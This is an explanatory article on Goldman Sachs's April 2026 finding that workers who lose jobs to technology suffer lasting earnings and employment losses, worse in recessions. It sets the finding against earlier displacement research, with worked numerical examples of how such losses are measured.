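# Goldman Sachs's April 2026 finding that losing a job to technology does more harm in a recession

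## Job loss, lasting earnings losses and how they are measured

In April 2026 Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, reported that Americans who had lost a job to new technology were still behind ten years later, compared with both people who had never lost a job and people laid off from more stable occupations. Those who had lost the job in a recession (a broad fall in economic activity lasting more than a few months) also spent longer out of work and were more likely to lose work again. Wallace reported for CNN, in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*, that the two economists identified occupations that various innovations had taken over since 1980 and followed the people who had worked in them, so the evidence comes from earlier technologies rather than artificial intelligence (AI). Goldman's economists studied AI-exposed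 jobs, those with many tasks that current AI could do, in a follow-up that Lichtenberg (2026) described that October in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

The April finding is part of a large body of research on what happens to people after a layoff, and it shares that research's terms and methods.

### What counts as displacement

A displaced worker loses a job because the employer closes, shrinks or cuts the position, and not through their own choice or conduct. The official US count, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. By that definition, employers displaced 7.4 million people from 2023 to 2025, of whom 3.3 million had held the job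 for at least three years. By January 2026, about two thirds of these longer-serving workers had a job again, 18 percent were unemployed, and the rest had left the labour force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work.

Researchers leave out quits and dismissals for cause because comparing pay before and after them would mix up the effect of losing a job with the reason it ended. People who quit often have something better lined up, and people dismissed for poor work might have earned less in later years anyway. The Princeton economist Farber (2015), in *Job Loss in the Great Recession and its Aftermath*, accordingly describes the target as job endings that follow from the employer's business decisions and have nothing to do with the particular employee.

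The line between quitting and being displaced is less clear in practice. Farber points out that a firm that wants fewer staff can freeze or cut pay and wait. Workers with good alternatives then quit and are not counted as displaced, while those with poor alternatives stay on at lower pay. The workers whom surveys record as displaced may therefore differ from the full group whose employers no longer wanted them. However, Farber adds that employers have limited room to cut wages in cash terms.

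A more important gap for this subject is that the survey does not list technology among the reasons for a job loss. Its questions, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) reproduces in full, offer six reasons: a closure or move, insufficient work, an abolished position, the end of a seasonal job, the failure of one's own business, or some other reason. Only the first three count as displacement. A typist whose firm bought word processors and a typist whose firm lost its largest client could both truthfully answer that their employer had abolished their position.

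Researchers who study technology and job loss have to infer why a worker was displaced, and Mei and Rindels inferred it from the worker's occupation. According to *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven falls in employment in each decade since 1980. They classified workers displaced from those occupations as technology-displaced, and those displaced from more stable occupations as "other displaced workers". This method will sometimes misclassify people, since a bookkeeper can lose a job to an ordinary bankruptcy in a decade when software is also reducing the number of bookkeeping jobs.

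### Why pay can stay low for years

Scarring is damage to pay or employment that lasts for years after a job loss. Some economists use the word only for damage caused by the suspicion later employers may have of people who were laid off. It is not obvious why scarring happens, since one might expect a competent worker who finds a new job within a few months to earn roughly what the old job paid.

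Lost seniority explains part of the drop in earnings. Pay tends to rise with years at one employer, because workers learn things that are useful only there and because some firms pay less early in a career and make up for it later. Displaced workers lose that advantage. Farber's estimates for people who had found new work, which adjust for age, schooling and other traits, show larger losses for those who had held the old job longer. Compared with people who had held it for less than a year, the change in weekly pay was about 12 percent worse for those who had held it for 3 to 10 years, 18 percent worse after 11 to 20 years and 29 percent worse after more than 20.

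Skills can also be tied to an occupation. A bookkeeper who loses a job because one firm closes can take the same skills to another firm. If accounting software has cut the demand for bookkeepers everywhere, moving to another firm helps much less. Mei and Rindels put most weight on this mechanism, in which the technology that removed the job also lowered the market value of the worker's skills.

Some firms pay more than others for similar work, and workers tend to move to better-paying firms over their careers, so a layoff can also lower their earnings by sending them back to a lower-paying one. Time out of work reduces earnings too, at first because people earn no wage while unemployed, and later if their skills fade or employers become wary of hiring them.

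*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) measures how much several of these causes contribute, using Washington State records on people who lost a job in a mass layoff between 2008 and 2010 after at least six years with the same employer. Five years later, these workers earned 16 percent less than a comparison group in steady employment. In the first year, nearly all of the loss came from lost hours of work. By the fifth year, about 70 percent came from lower hourly pay and the rest from lost hours.

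Losing an employer that paid well in general accounted for only about 17 percent of the fall in hourly pay. About 70 percent of the displaced workers moved to firms whose general pay level was at least as high as their old employer's, yet they still took substantial pay cuts. More than half of the fall (57 percent) came from losing a good match, meaning a job where the worker's abilities happened to suit the employer's needs or the employer's pay rules happened to favour the worker. The remaining 26 percent covers lost seniority, later employers' suspicion of displaced workers and anything else the method could not separate. The estimates come from one state in one very deep downturn, and Lachowska and colleagues warn against generalising from them too freely. Even so, the estimates make it seem unlikely that a displaced worker recovers simply by finding another well-paying firm.

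### Routine jobs and occupational downgrading

Economists who study automation usually sort work by its tasks. A routine job consists mostly of tasks that follow set rules, such as filing, bookkeeping or machine operation. This work is the easiest to automate because someone can write the rules down.

Automating a task does not always remove the job. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) gives the example of cash machines, which spread through American banks in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines took over dispensing cash, but the number of bank tellers rose because banks opened more branches and tellers spent their time explaining financial services. Teller employment fell only later, as banking moved online.

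Occupational downgrading is a move, after a job loss, into more routine work that needs fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. An accounts supervisor who takes a data-entry job has downgraded. The term describes the content of the work, not the wage. A person can take simpler work at a similar wage, and many of the Washington workers lost pay without moving to a lower-paying class of employer. Simpler work usually pays less, though, and it is the kind of work that the next round of automation is likely to reach. Mei and Rindels treat downgrading as the main reason workers displaced by technology fall behind.

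Comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are weakest on the kinds of tasks each can automate. Earlier technologies automated routine physical work in factories and routine mental work in offices. According to the Congressional Research Service, generative AI learns from examples instead of following written instructions. It can therefore take on writing, programming and other tasks that once depended on experience. Workers affected by earlier technologies could often avoid lasting harm by getting more education, but it is uncertain whether this will still work when AI can do some of the work people studied for.

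### Measuring a loss against what would have happened

An earnings loss is the difference between what a displaced worker earns and what the same person would have earned without the layoff. Researchers can't observe the second figure, so they estimate it from a comparison group of similar people who kept their jobs. The size of the estimated loss depends on which group they choose.

Suppose three people each earn $50,000 a year. The first keeps their job, the second loses a job in a stable occupation, and the third loses a job in an occupation that technology is shrinking. The table shows invented earnings for each person ten years later, depending on whether the layoffs happen in a normal year or a recession. All amounts are real earnings, meaning they are adjusted for inflation.

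| | Normal year: earnings after ten years | Growth | Recession: earnings after ten years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | $60,000 | 20% | $60,000 | 20% |
| Other displaced worker | $56,000 | 12% | $53,000 | 6% |
| Technology-displaced worker | $52,000 | 4% | $47,000 | −6% |

In the normal year, the technology-displaced worker earns $2,000 more than at the start, so a simple before-and-after comparison shows no loss. But that worker's earnings grew 16 percentage points less than those of the worker who was never displaced (4 percent versus 20 percent), and this gap is the full loss from displacement. The gap with the other displaced worker is 8 points, which is the extra loss from being displaced by technology rather than by an ordinary layoff. These gaps in earnings growth differ from the percentage gaps in pay. The technology-displaced worker's $52,000, for example, is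 about 13 percent below the $60,000 earned by the worker who was never displaced.

In the recession, the technology-displaced worker's gap to the never-displaced person widens from 16 points to 26, and the gap to the other displaced worker widens from 8 to 12. The recession therefore adds 10 points to the technology-displaced worker's loss. It adds 6 points to the other displaced worker's loss too, so only 4 come from the combination of technology and recession. Mei and Rindels's recession result corresponds to those 4 points. It measures how much the gap between technology-displaced and other displaced workers grows in a downturn, in weeks of unemployment and in the risk of later trouble. It leaves out the harm that a recession does to both groups, so reading it as the full harm of being laid off in a recession would understate that harm.

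Farber measured the loss from displacement by comparing the change in displaced workers' earnings with the change in a comparison group's earnings. In the 1980s, displaced workers who went from one full-time job to another earned about 9 percent less afterwards, while the comparison group's earnings rose by about 4.5 percent over the same period, so the loss was about 13 percent. In the late 1990s, displaced workers' pay fell by less than 1 percent, but the comparison group's rose by 6.9 percent, so the loss was nearly 8 percent. These figures understate the losses of displaced workers as a whole because they omit people who found no job or only a part-time one.

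The choice of comparison group can also distort estimates of earnings losses. Lachowska and colleagues compared their displaced workers with people who stayed at one employer for another seven years. A group chosen for its stability has escaped most bad luck, so a layoff will tend to look worse against it than against workers facing ordinary risks. The study partly offset this by including only people who had claimed unemployment benefit at some point, typically during a short temporary layoff, so that the comparison group had also been exposed to some insecurity. When technology displaces workers, pay in their shrinking occupation may already have been stagnating, in which case some of the gap between them and everyone else would have opened up without any layoffs.

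### Where the data come from

The government's Displaced Worker Survey is the broadest source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has run it every two years since 1984 as a supplement to its monthly household survey, which covers about 60,000 eligible households. It records why people lost their jobs, what those jobs were and what they earn now, and it allows comparisons across several recessions. Interviewers ask only once about the previous three years, so the survey cannot follow anyone for a decade. Faulty memory is also a problem. People report more job losses from the most recent year than from the two before it, and Farber notes that they may be more likely to remember the losses that hurt most.

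The survey's best-known earnings figure also lacks a comparison group. In the latest survey, about 49 percent of longer-serving displaced workers who had moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. That is a clear deterioration, but the figure only compares pay before and after the job loss. It doesn't account for the raises these workers would have had if they had kept their jobs.

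Tax, social security and unemployment insurance records are much better for measuring long-run pay. Employers file them, so they do not depend on memory, and they can be used to trace the earnings of large numbers of workers by quarter or year. But they generally do not show why a job ended. Lachowska and colleagues had to infer displacement from the size of the layoff. They counted a worker as displaced only if the worker left within a year of a quarter in which the employer's workforce was at least 30 percent below its earlier peak, and they excluded small employers. This method would miss two bookkeepers whose company replaced them with software and kept everyone else. State records also stop covering people who move away, become self-employed or work off the books, and they usually identify the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation, which a study of technology needs.

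Surveys that follow the same people for decades record both their occupations and what happens to them long after a job loss. Mei and Rindels used the National Longitudinal Surveys, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics sponsors, with more than 20,000 people in two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. These surveys can connect a layoff at 30 with the same person's job, savings, home and marriage at 40. They have two drawbacks for studying recessions. First, nearly everyone in the sample meets a given downturn at one of two stages of life (someone born in 1960 turned 48 in 2008, someone born in 1982 turned 26), which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from the effect of that particular recession. Second, only some of the participants were ever displaced, fewer from an occupation that technology was shrinking, and fewer still during a recession, so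 the recession estimates are based on the smallest groups in the study.

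## The Goldman Sachs study of April 2026

Mei and Rindels published their research note on Monday, 6 April 2026. The figures below come from press reports that quote it, mainly those by Lichtenberg in Fortune, Wallace for CNN and Sor (2026), in *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'*, for Business Insider. On several measures, workers who lost jobs to technology did worse over the following ten years than other displaced workers. The evidence on recessions covers only how long people were out of work, whether they became unemployed again and whether they left the labour force. None of the reports gives a recession figure for pay.

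### How Mei and Rindels grouped workers

Lichtenberg reported in October that the survey records go back to 1979. Mei and Rindels used them to compare workers displaced by technology with other displaced workers and with people who had never been displaced. The CHRO Association's *when tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years*, a short summary of the study, describes the shrinking occupations as involving a lot of routine work and the comparison occupations as steadier or growing.

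The economists picked the shrinking occupations separately for each decade, so the same occupation can fall into different groups at different times. For example, a photo lab worker who lost a job in 2005, after digital cameras had spread, would probably count as technology-displaced, while one who lost the same job in 1985, when nearly everyone used film, probably would not.

The press reports do not name the occupations, but a list of 25 that Goldman Sachs used in a separate analysis in October 2026 gives an idea of the kind of work involved. 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度* gives the full list, which includes typists, telephone operators, file clerks, proofreaders, travel agents, bookkeepers, bank tellers and photo processors. Employment in these occupations fell by about 25 percent on average in the five years after the new technology hit them. An occupation can shrink without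 displacing anyone if employers stop replacing people who leave, but in 17 of the 25 the fall came more from a rise in people leaving or losing their jobs than from slower hiring.

The October list also mixes occupations that shrank by very different amounts. Photo processing lost nearly 60 percent of its jobs in five years, so a displaced photo processor had little chance of finding the same work elsewhere. Someone displaced from an occupation that has lost a quarter of its jobs can still hope for another opening in it. If the April list was similarly mixed, its averages combine people whose occupation had nearly vanished with people who could have stayed in theirs.

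Another limitation is that the ten-year results mostly reflect technology from the 1980s to the early 2010s, because nobody who lost a job after April 2016 had ten years of later earnings when the note appeared.

### Pay on return to work

Technology-displaced workers took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job. They also returned to lower pay. HR Grapevine (2026) quotes the original sentence, in which they lost more than 3 percent, "compared with negligible losses for workers displaced from more stable occupations", and Wallace describes the loss the same way. Lichtenberg wrote that their losses were more than 3 percent larger than those of other displaced workers, which could be misread as a loss of 10.3 percent against one of 10 percent.

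For a worker who had earned $50,000 a year, a 3 percent pay cut costs $1,500 a year, and an extra month without a wage costs about $4,200 before any unemployment benefit. In the first year, the longer search therefore costs nearly three times as much as the lower pay. But the worker loses that month's wage only once, and if pay stays 3 percent lower, the total loss from the pay cut becomes larger during the third year.

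The negligible loss among other displaced workers is surprising given earlier research. Farber found a 9 percent cut in the 1980s for people who moved from one full-time job to another, and the Washington State workers whom Lachowska and colleagues studied were still 16 percent down after five years. This is probably partly because the National Longitudinal Surveys follow people from their youth and so record many job losses by workers with little seniority, whereas the Washington study included only workers with at least six years at one employer. Goldman's percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a long-serving employee stands to lose.

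The re-employment figures also leave out the raises that people who kept their jobs were getting, which the ten-year results take into account.

### The ten-year gap in dollars

Over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of technology-displaced workers "grow nearly 10 percentage points less than for never-displaced workers", according to the note, which Lichtenberg quotes. Their earnings grew 5 points less than those of other displaced workers, which implies that other displaced workers fell about 5 points behind people who never lost a job. So about half of the full gap is associated with displacement of any kind, and the other half with losing a job in a shrinking occupation.

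If workers earning $50,000 kept their jobs and their real earnings grew by 20 percent over the decade, they would end up earning $60,000. A similar worker who lost a job to technology would reach about $55,000, and one who lost a job for another reason would reach about $57,500. The technology-displaced worker's gap of $5,000 a year is 10 percent of starting pay, and it would be the same whatever growth one assumes for the people who kept their jobs.

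Some coverage describes a different quantity. Wallace wrote that after ten years, technology-displaced workers' earnings were 10 percentage points below those of people who had not lost a job, which most readers would take as a gap in the level of pay. Wilkins, in *People Who Lose Their Job to AI Are in for a World*, wrote that their earnings grew nearly 10 percent more slowly. These versions imply quite different earnings for the same $50,000 worker.

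| Version of the finding | Earnings after ten years | Gap with the never-displaced worker's $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth 10 percentage points lower: 10% instead of 20% (the note, in Lichtenberg) | $55,000 | $5,000 |
| Pay 10 percent lower (Wallace) | $54,000 | $6,000 |
| Growth 10 percent slower: 18% instead of 20% (Wilkins) | $59,000 | $1,000 |

The $5,000 figure follows the note's wording, which does not say whether Mei and Rindels counted growth from pay in the old job or in the first new one. If they counted from the old job, the figure already includes the 3 percent pay cut on re-employment. If they counted from the new job, the cut adds to the gap, and the worker would start again at $48,500, reach $53,350 and end $6,650 a year behind.

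The total loss over the decade depends on how quickly the gap opened. If it grew evenly, from $500 in the first year to $5,000 in the tenth, the technology-displaced worker would earn $27,500 less in total than the person who kept a job. If the full gap opened immediately and stayed, the loss would be $50,000. Compared with the other displaced worker, the loss would be half as large, roughly $14,000 to $25,000. About 3 of the 5 percentage points in this smaller gap were already there when people started their new jobs, which suggests that much of it opened early.

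These losses are smaller than some other research has found. The Center for Retirement Research's *Is Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?* uses administrative data on three recessions and finds that displaced workers' long-run earnings are roughly 30 to 40 percent below those of people of the same race who kept their jobs, compared with about 8 percent below for the technology-displaced worker in the example above. One possible reason for the difference is that the Center looked at job losses in recessions, while the Goldman figure averages over good and bad years.

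### Downgrading, home buying and marriage

Mei and Rindels attribute these losses mainly to occupational downgrading, which they could observe because the surveys record people's occupations before and after a job loss. The cause of the downgrading is less certain. In the passage that HR Grapevine quotes, the economists call it "likely" that the technology that eliminated the jobs had also made the workers' skills less valuable. Another possible cause is that people short of money took the first job they were offered. The longer search counts somewhat against this, since these workers took a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and people in a hurry should have found it sooner. Still, some may have held out for similar work and settled for less when their savings ran low.

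Downgrading could also explain why, as Sor reported, these workers' risk of another spell of unemployment stayed higher for the whole ten years. A typist who becomes a data-entry clerk has moved between two occupations on Goldman's October list, and may lose the new job to the next round of software. But the reports don't give the number of people who downgraded or the share of the ten-year gap that downgrading accounts for, so it is hard to tell whether downgrading matters more than lost seniority or the loss of a well-matched job.

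People who lost a job between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, Lichtenberg reported. Buying later leaves fewer years to pay down a mortgage and benefit from rising house prices, so a delay of a few years can still affect savings in middle age. The same group was also less likely to be married at any given age than people who had never been displaced.

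It is unclear how much of this is due to technology. The marriage comparison is with people who never lost a job, and the reports give no figure for other displaced workers. Any layoff at 30 might delay buying a home or marrying. People whose working lives were already unstable may also have been less likely to buy a home or marry early, even without losing a job.

### Younger, graduate and urban workers

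Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative real earnings over the ten years as other technology-displaced workers. If the average loss were $27,500 and the two groups were equally large, for example, these workers would have lost about $18,000 each and the others about $37,000.

Mei and Rindels attribute the difference to flexibility. These workers changed occupations more readily and more often moved up into analytical work that new technology makes more productive. Having spent less time in the lost job also helped. Lichtenberg reported Mei's explanation that these workers' skills were probably less tied to one occupation and so easier to use in another. This agrees with Farber's finding that losses rise with years in the old job. AllMind AI's *Goldman finds tech job displacement causes lasting wage losses*, an automated summary of a news report, lists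 retraining among the things that halved the loss, but Lichtenberg and Sor both report a much smaller benefit from it.

The three traits overlap, since many young graduates live in cities, and the reports don't make clear whether each trait halves the loss by itself, or whether the loss is halved as a percentage of earnings or in dollars. The difference matters because a graduate who earns $100,000 and loses 5 percent loses as much money as someone who earns $50,000 and loses 10 percent.

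The comparison by age is also partly a comparison between periods. Someone born in 1960 turned 40 in 2000, and someone born in 1982 turned 40 in 2022. Most of the evidence on displaced workers over 40 therefore comes from the 2000s and 2010s, while much of the evidence on younger ones comes from the 1980s and 1990s. If finding good work after a layoff became harder for everyone over that time, older workers would look less adaptable than they were.

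Mei and Rindels presented the result as evidence against the fear that AI will hit new graduates hardest, but it addresses only part of that fear, because only people who had a job can be counted as displaced. If AI takes over the tasks that firms used to give to beginners, a graduate may never be hired, and so would not appear among the technology-displaced workers.

### The recession result

Lichtenberg reported that the gap between workers displaced by technology and other displaced workers was wider when they lost their jobs in a recession. The difference in time unemployed grew by about three weeks, and the differences in the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labour force each grew by five percentage points. Wallace gives the same figures for time unemployed and later joblessness but does not mention people who left the labour force.

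Each of these figures is a difference between two differences. If T is the average outcome for technology-displaced workers and O is the average for other displaced workers, the figure is:

(T in a recession − O in a recession) − (T in normal times − O in normal times)

The table gives an example of all three. The changes in the gaps (3 weeks, 5 points and 5 points) are the study's results. The other numbers are invented, although the four-week gap in normal times is close to the extra month that Mei and Rindels found on average.

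| | Normal times | Recession | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks unemployed, technology-displaced | 16 | 27 | +11 |
| Weeks unemployed, other displaced | 12 | 20 | +8 |
| Gap in weeks | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Risk of renewed unemployment, technology-displaced | 25% | 38% | +13 points |
| Risk of renewed unemployment, other displaced | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
| Gap in risk | 5 points | 10 points | +5 points |
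| Risk of leaving the labour force, technology-displaced | 12% | 19% | +7 points |
| Risk of leaving the labour force, other displaced | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Gap in risk | 2 points | 7 points | +5 points |

As in the earlier example with earnings, the harm that falls on both groups cancels out, which here is 8 of the technology-displaced worker's 11 extra weeks. The omission is even larger if the technology-displaced worker in a recession is compared with an ordinary displaced worker in normal times. Of the 15-week difference between them (27 against 12), 4 weeks are associated with the shrinking occupation, 8 with the recession and 3 with the combination of the two. The "three more weeks" are therefore only a fifth of the total difference.

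A three-week change is still large when the gap is about four weeks. It fits the economists' warning, which Wallace quotes, of "substantially larger effects when job losses coincide with a recession".

However, the gap could widen by three weeks even if a recession lengthened everyone's search in the same proportion. In the table, other displaced workers' searches lengthen by two thirds, from 12 weeks to 20. The same increase would turn a 16-week search into one of nearly 27 weeks, widening the gap from 4 weeks to almost 7. Technology-displaced workers would still go those extra weeks without pay, but the recession would not have made their skills or occupations a special handicap. If the next recession were mild and lengthened all searches by a quarter, it would widen a four-week gap by only one week.

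This explanation works less well for renewed unemployment with the table's numbers. Other displaced workers' risk rises by two fifths, from 20 to 28 percent. The same proportional rise would take technology-displaced workers from 25 to 35 percent, widening the gap by 2 points instead of the table's 5. Applying this test to the actual study would require the starting risks, which the press reports leave out.

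The reports also do not give the period over which the risks apply. A five-point increase in the risk of renewed unemployment is moderate if it is measured over a decade. But if the annual risk rose from 5 to 10 percent, the share of people who became unemployed again within ten years would rise from about 40 to about 65 percent. Similarly, leaving the labour force could mean a few months of caring for a child or a permanent end to paid work.

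### Whether a recession also deepens the loss of pay

The figures on time out of work and later joblessness support the claim that losing a job to technology does more harm in a recession. Lichtenberg, Wallace and Sor give no separate recession figures for ten-year earnings, pay on re-employment, downgrading, home buying or marriage. AllMind AI's summary, which draws on an Investing.com report, lists only the same three recession outcomes.

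Mei and Rindels phrased their conclusion more broadly. In the version Sor quotes, AI-driven displacement could impose lasting costs, and these effects "could be substantially larger" in a recession. The ten-year earnings gap may also be larger in a recession, as this wording might suggest, but that would be an inference from the results on joblessness.

The inference is reasonable because people who spend more time out of work usually earn less. For a worker on $50,000, three more weeks of unemployment cost about $2,900. A second spell of unemployment lasting 20 weeks would cost about $19,000, so raising the risk of one by five percentage points adds a little under $1,000 to the average loss. Leaving the labour force could matter more than the longer search and the second spell combined. If five more workers in every hundred leave and stay out for two years, the average loss across all hundred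 is $5,000.

A study of earnings could miss this last loss entirely. Suppose 100 workers would each have earned $55,000 at the end of the decade, but five of them leave the labour force. The average across all 100 falls to $52,250, while the average among the 95 still working remains $55,000. The reports do not say whether Mei and Rindels counted people without earnings. If those people were left out, a recession could do considerable harm without changing the ten-year earnings figure.

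Downgrading is harder to predict. With fewer vacancies, more people may have to accept simpler work. But some of those with the poorest prospects may stop working, and they would not count as having moved to a more routine job.

### How precise the recession figures are

The press reports give neither a margin of error nor the number of people behind the recession estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that the surveys recorded 8,000 displacements, 800 of them from shrinking occupations, and that 150 of those 800 and 1,200 of the other 7,200 happened in a recession. Given the risks of renewed unemployment in the table, the five-point result would have a margin of error of about nine points either way at the 95 percent level. The true effect could then range from narrowing the gap by 4 points to widening it by 14.

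Most of that uncertainty comes from the group of 150. Even with 1,000 people in that group and the others unchanged, the margin would be about five points, as large as the result itself. The actual groups may have been larger, and statistical adjustments can reduce the margin. All three outcomes moved in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent evidence, since someone who has searched for months is also more likely to give up looking. The general findings are likely to be more precise because they use everyone whom technology displaced, in good years and bad.

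A larger survey would not solve the problem of having so few recessions to study. The United States had six between 1980 and 2020, and they differed greatly in length and depth. The recession of 2007 to 2009 was much deeper than those of 1990 and 2001, so it probably supplies a large share of the cases, especially for the younger generation. Someone born in 1982 was 19 in the 2001 recession, in their mid-twenties during the one that began in 2007, and about 38 in 2020. If the 2007 recession was unusually hard on people from shrinking occupations, the study's average would exaggerate the harm an ordinary recession does to them.

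### Who loses a job in a recession

A recession may also change which workers firms lay off, which could affect the result even in very large samples. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If so, the group counted as displaced by technology in a recession would include fewer people who worked in shrinking occupations but lost their jobs for ordinary reasons.

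This change could widen the gap even if finding a job became no harder for any given worker. Suppose that workers whom technology really replaced take eight weeks longer to find a job than other displaced workers, in good times and bad, while misclassified workers take no longer. If technology really replaced half of the technology-displaced group in normal times, the average gap is four weeks. If that share rises to seven eighths in a recession, the gap grows by three weeks, to seven, solely because the makeup of the group has changed.

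Other changes could hide some of the harm. In good times, a firm that cuts a few positions may choose the people it values least. In a recession, it may close a whole department and lay off its best staff too. Those stronger workers should find jobs more easily than the people firms usually lay off, which would make the recession look less damaging than it is. The effect on the gap depends on whether this happens more in shrinking occupations or in stable ones.

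The mix of other displaced workers also changes in a recession, because recessions hit construction and parts of manufacturing hard. Some of those employers hire again when orders return, so a builder may get back to similar work, while a typist whose firm used the downturn to switch to computers may not. The gap would reflect a real difference in their prospects, but part of the widening would come from the larger number of builders in the comparison group.

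Comparing people of the same age and education, with the same time in the old job, would remove some of these differences. It is unclear from the press reports which of these factors Mei and Rindels adjusted for. This matters to anyone using the result to decide when layoffs should happen. If the recession itself widens the gap by three weeks, a bookkeeper whose firm waits until the recovery to automate the job would fall less far behind other displaced workers. If the gap widens because different people lose work in a recession, the bookkeeper would still benefit from searching in a better job market, but would fall just as far behind other displaced workers.

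## Mass layoffs in good and bad years, 1974 to 2008

The Goldman recession figures compare two groups of displaced workers, so they leave out the harm that a downturn does to both. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimated that harm from American social security records. Over the two decades after losing a long-held job in a mass layoff, men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. These figures cover all mass layoffs, whether or not technology caused them.

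### How the study defined a mass layoff

The records give each person's yearly earnings from each employer between 1974 and 2008. Davis and von Wachter took a one percent sample of men and studied those who lost jobs between 1980 and 2005. They included only men who were 50 or younger, had earned money from the same main employer in each of the three previous years, and worked for a firm with at least 50 employees.

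He counted as displaced if his earnings from that employer stopped in a year when the firm had a mass layoff, meaning its workforce had shrunk by 30 to 99 percent over two years. The upper limit excludes firms that only seemed to vanish because their records changed, but it also excludes complete closures. Two more conditions screen out temporary swings. The firm could not have grown by more than 30 percent in the year before the decline began, and its workforce still had to be below 90 percent of the starting level a year after the layoff. Some of these men will have quit, but firms that shrink this much do so mostly through layoffs.

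Men in the comparison group met the same conditions on age, tenure and firm size but stayed with their employer in that year and the next two. Davis and von Wachter compared how much each group's earnings changed from their earlier level, adjusting for age and for differences in pay growth between high and low earners. They counted men with no earnings as zeros in the averages, so the losses include pay lost while out of work.

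In the first year, men who lost their jobs in a recession earned less than they otherwise would have, by an amount equal to 39 percent of their previous pay. For men laid off in an expansion, the gap was 25 percent. Ten to twenty years later, it was still 15 to 20 percent for the recession group and about 10 percent for the expansion group.

### Adding up twenty years of losses

To express these losses as one number, Davis and von Wachter calculated their present value, which turns a series of future amounts into a single sum today. A later loss counts for less, because a smaller sum set aside now would grow to cover it. They assumed growth of 5 percent a year on top of inflation, and this is the discount rate. If L₁ is the loss in the year of the layoff, L₂ the loss in the next year and so on, then:

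present value = L₁ + L₂/1.05 + L₃/1.05² + … + L₂₀/1.05¹⁹

A loss of $10,000 counts in full this year, as about $6,100 ten years from now, and as about $4,000 in the twentieth and last year of the sum.

For a worker who had earned $60,000 a year, a loss of 1.4 years' earnings is $84,000 and a loss of 2.8 years' is $168,000. The first is equivalent to losing about $6,400 a year for twenty years, or $128,000 before discounting, and the second to losing about $12,800 a year, or $257,000. Actual losses start higher than this and then shrink. A discount rate of 2 percent would raise the present values of these constant yearly losses to about $107,000 and $214,000, but the second would still be twice the first.

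| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Share of years, 1980–2005 | Loss in years of previous earnings | Loss for a worker on $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 23% | 1.06 | $64,000 |
| 5 to 5.9% | 35% | 1.56 | $94,000 |
| 6 to 6.9% | 13% | 1.58 | $95,000 |
| 7 to 7.9% | 21% | 2.07 | $124,000 |
| 8% or more | 8% | 2.82 | $169,000 |

The bottom row covers only about two of the 26 years, both in the early 1980s, so the 2.8 figure mostly describes one deep recession. The trend across all the years is more reliable. Each extra point of unemployment added about 0.23 years of earnings to the loss, or $13,800 for the worker on $60,000, with a margin of error from roughly $4,000 to $23,000. Unemployment accounts for only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in losses. The later years of each loss are also partly assumed, because nobody laid off after 1988 had twenty years of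 later records by 2008. Beyond the tenth year, Davis and von Wachter let the losses shrink at an average rate.

Sorting layoffs by official recession dates gives a narrower contrast, with losses of 1.6 years of earnings in expansions and 2.5 in recessions. Once Davis and von Wachter accounted for the unemployment rate, whether the layoff came in an official recession made no statistically significant difference. A layoff early in a weak recovery can therefore cost as much as one in the recession itself. American unemployment peaked in October 2009, four months after the recession had officially ended. If Mei and Rindels used the official dates in the Goldman study, their "normal times" include people who were looking for work in one of the worst job markets in decades, and they probably underestimate the effect of a recession.

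More people also lose their jobs in mass layoffs during recessions. Among the men in the study's target group, the share who lost a job this way rose from 1.9 percent in 1980 to 5.0 percent in 1983.

### Lower-paid occupations or lower-paying employers

Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) gives the simplest reason recessions make job loss worse: more people compete for each opening, and they stay out of work longer. But neither a longer search by itself nor economists' standard models of unemployment explain why pay is still low ten years later. In the most successful model that Davis and von Wachter tested, losing a job cost workers less than a quarter of what it cost them in the records, and hardly more in bad times than in good times.

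*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2021) attributes the lasting losses to people who end up in lower-paid occupations. Huckfeldt ranked occupations by average pay and studied nearly 25,000 people in the Displaced Worker Survey from 1984 to 2018 who had gone from one full-time job to another. People who had moved to a lower-paid occupation were earning about 13 percent less, relative to their old pay, than those who had stayed in the same one. People who had moved to a higher-paid occupation did no worse than those who stayed. Losing a job in a recession raised the chance of a downward move by 3 percentage points, from about 27 percent in the study's reference group, and did not raise the chance of an upward one.

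Huckfeldt used a household survey from 1968 to 1997 to follow people for ten years after a job loss. People who changed occupation after losing a job earned 42 percent less in the year of the loss and still about 10 percent less ten years later. Those who stayed in their occupation earned 21 percent less at first, and their earnings recovered within a few years.

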